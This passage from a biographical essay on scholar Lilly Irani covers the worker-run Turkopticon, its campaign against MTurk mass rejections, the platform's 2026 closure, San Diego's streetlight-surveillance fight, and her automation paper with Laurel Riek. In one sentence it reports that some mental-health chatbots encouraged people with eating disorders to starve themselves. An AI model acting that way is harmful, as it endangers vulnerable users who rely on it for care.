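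Irani describes the 20,000 people as writing reviews, but she and Silberman had earlier counted about 1,000 reviewers and 20,000 visitors in an average month, so most users must have been reading. A few prolific reviewers therefore did much of the writing, which fits her account of exhaustion.

In 2019 she won a grant to rebuild the software so that workers could run it, and to hire an organizer. She and Silberman held a series of workshops and invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon. Forty workers took part. They decided instead to spend the money on training workers and allies to organize, because workers already knew how people on MTurk dealt with one another. A committee with members in the United States, Britain and Venezuela took over, and only MTurk workers could vote on key decisions. The Employee Rights Center, a workers' organization in San Diego, mentored the organizers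 and handled payments that the university was poorly set up to make.

Handing over the software was harder. Irani first recruited two workers to learn web programming with a tutor, but they found that Turkopticon depended on layers of code that take years to master. She then hired two undergraduates to rebuild it with ready-made products, but the cheap ones were designed for online shops and publishers, and the only one flexible enough cost too much. Finally, volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition agreed to maintain the code under the committee's direction, so the workers controlled what the software should do but still relied on others to program it.

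Sherry Stanley, the first worker to become lead organizer, had turned to MTurk in rural West Virginia when coal jobs were disappearing and she had no transportation. Her successor, Krystal Kauffman, had started in 2015 after an illness meant she had to work from home. Another organizer, Krista Pawloski, was among about 30 workers who told Turkopticon that they could not get into their accounts, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work*. She estimated that her account held up to $200 of her earnings.

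Contesting account suspensions became a large part of the organizers' work, and they had some success. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani 2026) explains that Amazon's checks assumed one account meant one person, and could punish ordinary households that broke this assumption. In one case, Amazon suspended a woman for two weeks after its software detected her and her son on the same home network. She appealed and heard nothing, but when Turkopticon contacted Amazon, the company investigated and admitted its mistake. The organizers also sent Amazon a weekly report on bad requesters, so after ten years of complaints about doing the company's repair work, they were still doing it.

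### The campaign against mass rejections

The new committee surveyed workers in 2020 to find a cause that would not divide them. Minimum pay was too divisive, but an overwhelming majority thought mass rejections were unfair. The petition that followed in 2021 proposed a modest change. Requesters could still reject all the work and refuse to pay for it, but Amazon would limit how many rejections from one requester's mass rejection counted toward a worker's approval rate, with a suggested limit of ten a day. Under that rule, the approval rate of the newer worker in the illustration, who had 100 tasks rejected in one day, would fall to about 99 percent instead of 90.9. The petition also included a request that Amazon consult the workers' forums on further solutions.

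A few thousand people signed. Amazon corresponded and met with the committee over three years without committing to anything. Pawloski recalled that the organizers came to their last meeting with a woman whose approval rate had fallen so far that she could no longer work on MTurk. According to Pawloski, Amazon's representatives agreed that the rejections were unfair but would not remove them from workers' records, claiming they could not.

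In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected the work on all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. According to the organizers, Amazon's representatives admitted six months later that an error in the task's code had caused the wrongful rejections. One asked the organizers if they knew what name the company was now using. Amazon still refused to compensate the workers for lost pay or for the harm to their approval rates, although its terms prohibited rejecting work without good reason. The unpaid wages came to only about $700, so the cost of back pay can hardly explain the refusal. Irani and Silberman had suggested a broader reason in 2013, when they pointed out that Amazon earned its fees from the volume of tasks and had more workers than it needed.

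These admissions come from Turkopticon's organizers. Irani raised money for the committee and worked with it, so she is not a neutral historian of the campaign. She writes that she left some things out to avoid putting organizers at a disadvantage. She acknowledges that the campaign failed to win its demands, but credits it with building alliances and showing workers how Amazon and its requesters operated.

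### Beyond Mechanical Turk

By 2024 much of the data work for AI had moved to other platforms, and many MTurk workers used several. In May that year Kauffman announced that Turkopticon would help "ALL data workers", while continuing the campaign against mass rejections. Its organizers contributed to the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers in countries including Kenya, Syria and Venezuela research their own working conditions. In a review of 2025, Turkopticon said it had worked on a report about American data workers with a union at Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also listed interviews, talks to school officials and a workshop on running a worker-led organization. These activities brought workers into public debate, but Turkopticon reported no new concession from a platform in the review.

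News that Amazon would close MTurk broke on August 25, 2026. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, reports that only a fraction of users saw the yellow banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she encountered heard from one another. The banner said Amazon regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment", without saying what it had assessed. An e-mail two days later thanked workers for "helping shape the crowdsourcing space" and asked them to update their payment details. MTurk closed on September 30, and the approval rates that workers had spent years protecting became useless.

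In an article published on September 1, Kauffman protested that a month was too little notice for people who had relied on the income, and asked readers to press Congress for a federal law protecting data workers. She wrote that hundreds of thousands would lose their platform, but that figure is closer to the number registered than the number working. Irani cites a 2020 study that found about 30,000 active in a given month. Kauffman argued that Amazon had built a business on the labor of people who depended on the platform and could now abandon them.

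## At UC San Diego: appointments, labor research and positions on AI, 2013–2026

Irani, a computer scientist, joined UC San Diego's Department of Communication as an assistant professor in 2013, the year she finished her doctorate, and she worked there for most of Turkopticon's history. She told the UCSD Design Lab that many of the hard problems in technology concern its social effects more than how to make an algorithm work. She said the department therefore offers "a full-stack education", using programmers' term for covering every layer of a system.

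### Rank and offices

Irani organized the Design Lab's speaker series from 2014 and became an affiliate of the lab in 2016. European Forum Alpbach also lists her as a research fellow at Leuphana University in 2016 and, in 2017, as a special adviser to Coworker.org, which helps employees campaign for changes at work. By 2020 she was an associate professor, a rank that normally comes with tenure at the University of California.

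Irani was still an associate professor in 2026, and her department's director of graduate studies, according to UC San Diego. She called herself "Professor" on her Bluesky profile in November 2025, but American academics of every rank use that word, so it isn't evidence of a promotion.

The biography for her 2025 talk *Who is Steering AI?* also lists the university's Institute for Practical Ethics, its program in Critical Gender Studies, and editorial roles at *Public Culture*, *Design and Culture* and *New Technology, Work, and Employment*. Her department's page, where the list of publications stops in 2019, includes positions on AI Now's Academic Council and the editorial board of *Catalyst*, a journal of feminist STS. The biography omits both, and she may have given them up.

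### The streetlights

Irani's best documented dispute in San Diego was over streetlights with cameras and microphones, which she later cited as an example of innovation as an ideology. In the summer of 2019 Khalid Alexander, a community organizer, went to a public forum about the lights. The only other people there were the presenters: a police captain, a city employee and an executive from General Electric, which made the lights. Irani and Alexander (2021) recall in *The Oversight Bloc* that he then called the Tech Workers Coalition. Irani, one of its organizers, came to the next forum.

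The city's promotional film called the data from the lights "the new bacon" because it supposedly went with anything. A city employee explained that "civic entrepreneurs" would build businesses on it, such as an app for finding parking downtown. Irani, who had just published a book about entrepreneurs as model citizens, took this as code for gentrification. She expected companies to use residents' data without their consent to reshape the city for richer and whiter people. At the same forum, refugee advocates feared that police might analyze behavior near mosques, and groups working with homeless people expected the city to use the cameras to find encampments.

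Within a month, thirty organizations had formed the TRUST SD Coalition. They wanted the city to stop using the lights, release records of how it had used them, and pass a law giving the public and the city council a say over all of San Diego's surveillance technology. The technology workers helped mainly by checking what officials said. When a police officer told the forum that the cameras did not record private property, an engineer got the officer to admit that they did and that software removed the footage afterward. Another technology worker read the city's contract and found that GE owned the data and the city only subscribed to it.

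Irani also ran a hackathon, the format she had criticized in Delhi. She asked students to build creepy examples of what the lights could already do, hoping to alarm the council. The discovery that the system did not deliver the data city planners had been promised mattered more than the demos. A journalist published the story in April 2020. By May, the city was proposing pandemic budget cuts, and the council refused to pay for the system. Irani wrote of "broken promises on civic innovation" in a report published that year and quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

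In September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras turned off. The city lost access to the footage, but Irani and Alexander wrote in December 2021 that the cameras were still recording because a later owner of the network, Ubicquia, refused to stop. Irani helped draft the legislation that followed, according to UC San Diego Design Lab's *San Diego council committee unanimously approves ordinances targeting surveillance technology*. The legislation required city departments to publish a use policy and an impact report before acquiring surveillance technology. It also set up a Privacy Advisory Board that excluded anyone with a financial stake in companies selling such technology. Irani and Alexander date the council's unanimous vote to November 2020, but Voice of San Diego's *Streetlight Surveillance San Diego* (2020) describes what passed that year as a first draft. Tamrat, a reporter for *Voice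 & Viewpoint*, gives the approval date as August 2, 2022. Gizmodo reported that under the final measure the council decides on new technologies and reviews their use every year.

The police still got streetlight cameras back. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports that the council let them use cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights. The digital rights group EFF says later amendments exempted many police technologies from review. In November 2025 the Privacy Advisory Board voted unanimously against the city's plate readers, and Irani reposted an appeal for residents to comment. A month later, the council voted 5 to 3 to keep all 54 surveillance technologies in use.

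Irani and Alexander had worried that advisory boards might approve whatever the police wanted. In this case the board objected, but elected politicians overruled it. The two had also written that the ordinance was a tool for organizing and guaranteed nothing, which fits what happened. The ordinance did make the city's decisions more open. Council members had approved the original streetlights without public discussion, but they heard nearly six hours of testimony and debate before the 2025 vote.

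Much of the coalition's evidence came from public records, which showed that the city had considered making money from the data and had paid for the lights partly with federal grants meant to benefit low-income neighborhoods. In 2021 Irani published *Redacted* with Jesse Marx, a reporter at Voice of San Diego. The title refers to text that officials black out before releasing a document. That June, Marx reported that the city had tried to withhold a memo that was already public.

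### The Labor Center

UC San Diego launched its Labor Center on April 12, 2023, according to the center's *News & Events*. Irani is its faculty director. The center is one of nine across the University of California that do research and policy work on labor. Its Labor Summer program places students with unions and community organizations. Its first executive director, Satomi Rash-Zeigler, came from the region's labor council after twenty years in the labor movement.

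Irani and Rash-Zeigler planned the center's first conference, on AI. Irani told UC San Diego that she wanted to pass on specialists' concerns and hear what workers were seeing "on the shop floor". California legislators were preparing many bills on AI at the time, and she wanted workers to have a say in them. The conference, "Good Tech for Good Jobs", brought together labor activists, technologists and policy makers on December 16 and 17, 2024.

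The center also works on industries that supply electric vehicles and AI. The area around the Salton Sea, in Imperial County, has large reserves of lithium, which manufacturers need for batteries. Irani said mining it could change local people's lives, and that workers and residents needed data to negotiate. At a later symposium, the center and its counterpart at UC Riverside took up proposals for very large data centers in the region. Participants discussed how many lasting jobs the projects would bring and how they would affect water supplies, air quality and electricity bills. The center does not mention Irani in its account of the symposium, so her part in it is unclear.

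She also co-directs the university's Just Transitions Initiative. A "just transition" is the labor movement's term for a move to a cleaner economy that does not put the burden on workers. In an earlier project with a similar aim, she and colleagues at the Design Lab worked with United Taxi Workers San Diego on a digital service for booking taxis to and from public transit. They hoped to make transit more useful while protecting drivers' wages.

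### Research on the workers' side

Irani interviewed two representatives of the taxi workers and two of Turkopticon for The Capacitor Collective's *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry* (2025). She also wrote the book's main essay with five other scholars. Workers' inquiry is research done with workers to help them organize, and the six took the idea from Italian radicals who studied factories in the 1960s and 1970s. The essay's modern examples include rideshare drivers who share screenshots to work out why the same trip pays them different amounts, and warehouse workers who look for the points where a stoppage would hurt the company most.

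Irani and her co-authors complain that academics "parachute" into communities of gig workers, collect what they need and publish it where the workers cannot afford to read it. Technology companies, meanwhile, pay for think tanks, conferences and university chairs, and hire some of their critics. The six conclude that the industry has its own research strategy and that this strategy dominates. The full title of Irani's 2025 talk, "Who is Steering AI? From Tech Oligarchs to Worker Power", touches on the same struggle.

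They describe workers' inquiry as always on labor's side and always anticapitalist, and argue that researchers who are open about where they stand produce more robust knowledge. This openness does help readers allow for possible bias. But researchers committed to a campaign also have a reason to keep quiet about findings that would damage it, and Irani has acknowledged leaving things out of her history of Turkopticon to protect its organizers.

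### "The Future Is Rosie?"

Irani's most direct statement on AI and jobs is *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025), a paper with Laurel Riek, a roboticist at UC San Diego. In it, they answer five arguments for automation that they often hear from other technologists. They call these arguments disempowering because they discourage engineers from questioning their own projects. Their method comes from labor organizers, who "inoculate" people by raising a common argument themselves and then answering it. Riek and Irani describe the paper as, in a sense, a "motivated literature review", so readers can expect a case for one side. They focus mainly on North America, where companies have money to gamble on automation and unions have struggled to restrain them.

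Riek and Irani first answer the argument that nobody wants the jobs robots will take. They agree that robots should clear mines and clean up toxic waste, but say that many other "dirty" or "dull" jobs are bad because of how employers run them. Caring for an old person can be safe and satisfying work for someone with enough time, proper equipment and decent pay. Studies find that sanitation workers, gravediggers and oil rig workers usually see themselves positively. This doesn't show that they would want to keep their jobs, because people can be proud of a job and still be glad to leave it. Riek and Irani's better point is that the people who do the work should judge whether to change it or get rid of it.

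The second argument is that a shortage of workers makes robots necessary. Riek and Irani answer that shortages usually come from low pay, costly child care, burnout or tight public budgets, and that technology does not address these causes. Their most alarming example is mental health care, where companies offered chatbots in place of scarce counselors, and some of the chatbots encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves. This answer works less well for Japan, which they also discuss. Better wages can draw people into elder care from other jobs, but that leaves other employers short of staff, and an aging country has fewer young workers. Immigration would ease the shortage if voters accepted it.

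The third argument is that technology can "augment" workers instead of replacing them, as many designers hope. Riek and Irani reply that augmenting and replacing workers are hard to separate. Personnel staff at the bank JPMorgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise worked alongside AI tools for a year, which trained the tools to take over key parts of their jobs. Riek and Irani also describe robots that workers abandoned. A Japanese nursing home put a machine for lifting patients in a closet within days, because residents found it uncomfortable and staff wanted to care for people with their own hands.

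The tools at the bank threatened jobs because they worked, but the lifting robot failed and so threatened no one's job. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025), another HCI paper, gives a further reason to doubt promises of augmentation, reporting little evidence that the principles of "human-centered" AI have reached patents or had much effect in practice. It proposes rewarding HCI researchers for practical results, whereas Riek and Irani put more weight on workers' power.

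Riek and Irani respond to the promise of new and better jobs by arguing that, for thirty years, automation has displaced more work than it has created. Automation alone can't explain employment over that period, since the United States added tens of millions of jobs as its economy grew. They are more persuasive about the quality of the new work. Attendants at self-checkout machines hurry between stations entering override codes. In an automated recycling plant, workers step in when bags wet from rain cause the AI to make errors. A survey of more than 300 executives found that most thought retraining was important but very few had invested in it. Riek and Irani also say that robots will always need people to look after them, but studies of today's machines can't establish that.

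Riek and Irani's most useful evidence is a comparison of machine shops. In Chemnitz, Germany, managers sent specifications to trained machinists, who decided how to use advanced machine tools, and strong unions helped them keep control of their work. At Caterpillar and John Deere in the United States, engineers specified each part and process in detail for machinists to carry out, with worse results when the design had problems. They write that the Germans "augment their craft with automation". The German case weakens their answer to the third argument, because it shows that augmentation can last where workers have enough power to defend it.

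The last argument Riek and Irani dispute is that automation will give everyone more leisure. They point to the history of housework, which took American women as much time after washing machines and refrigerators arrived as before, because standards of cleanliness rose. Employers similarly fill the time machines save with more customer calls or cleaner storefronts. An economist could reply that industrial workers now have far shorter weeks than their great-grandparents did, and that rising productivity made this affordable. Riek and Irani would credit the unions and laws that secured those hours. These explanations can both be right, but then the claim that "automation by itself does not produce leisure time" is narrower than it sounds, because shorter hours without loss of pay would have been much harder to win without the machines.

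More recent, though limited, evidence comes from the University of California, Irani's employer. In *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance*, published on October 22, 2026, the University of California Faculty Association says that AI on campus has mainly produced overwork, anxious students and frustrated faculty. It says professors now take extra steps to check that students did their own work, and many students reach advanced classes less prepared because they relied on AI in earlier ones. This supports Riek and Irani's conclusion, but they blame employers who want more from their staff, whereas much of the extra work here came from students' use of AI. The association is also campaigning for faculty control over AI, and its complaints do not show how many extra hours faculty work.

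### What Riek and Irani recommend

Riek and Irani want technologists to slow automation down so that more people can shape it, and to put good jobs and good results before productivity or profit in their designs. They also urge technologists to learn from efforts in the Global South and to deal with automation in their own working lives. Above all, they think good intentions and careful user studies are not enough without collective power.

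One of their examples comes from a hospital where Riek's team tested a robot it had spent years designing with clinicians. The first thing a nurse said was, "Oh, you're here to take my job away." Others called the robot cute and took selfies with it. One of them wore a pin that read "Trust Nurses, Not AI", a slogan of National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. A survey of how people liked the robot could have recorded that person as a satisfied user, but it would have missed the union's question about who decides how hospitals use AI.

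The University of California Faculty Association makes a similar demand for professors. In a statement, it calls for the faculty's Senate, rather than senior administrators, to have authority over AI, and for instructors to choose the technology in their own classrooms. The statement does not name Irani, so it is evidence of the debate at her workplace but not of her own view. Professors start from a stronger position than most of the workers she has studied, because their Senate already has a formal role in running the university.
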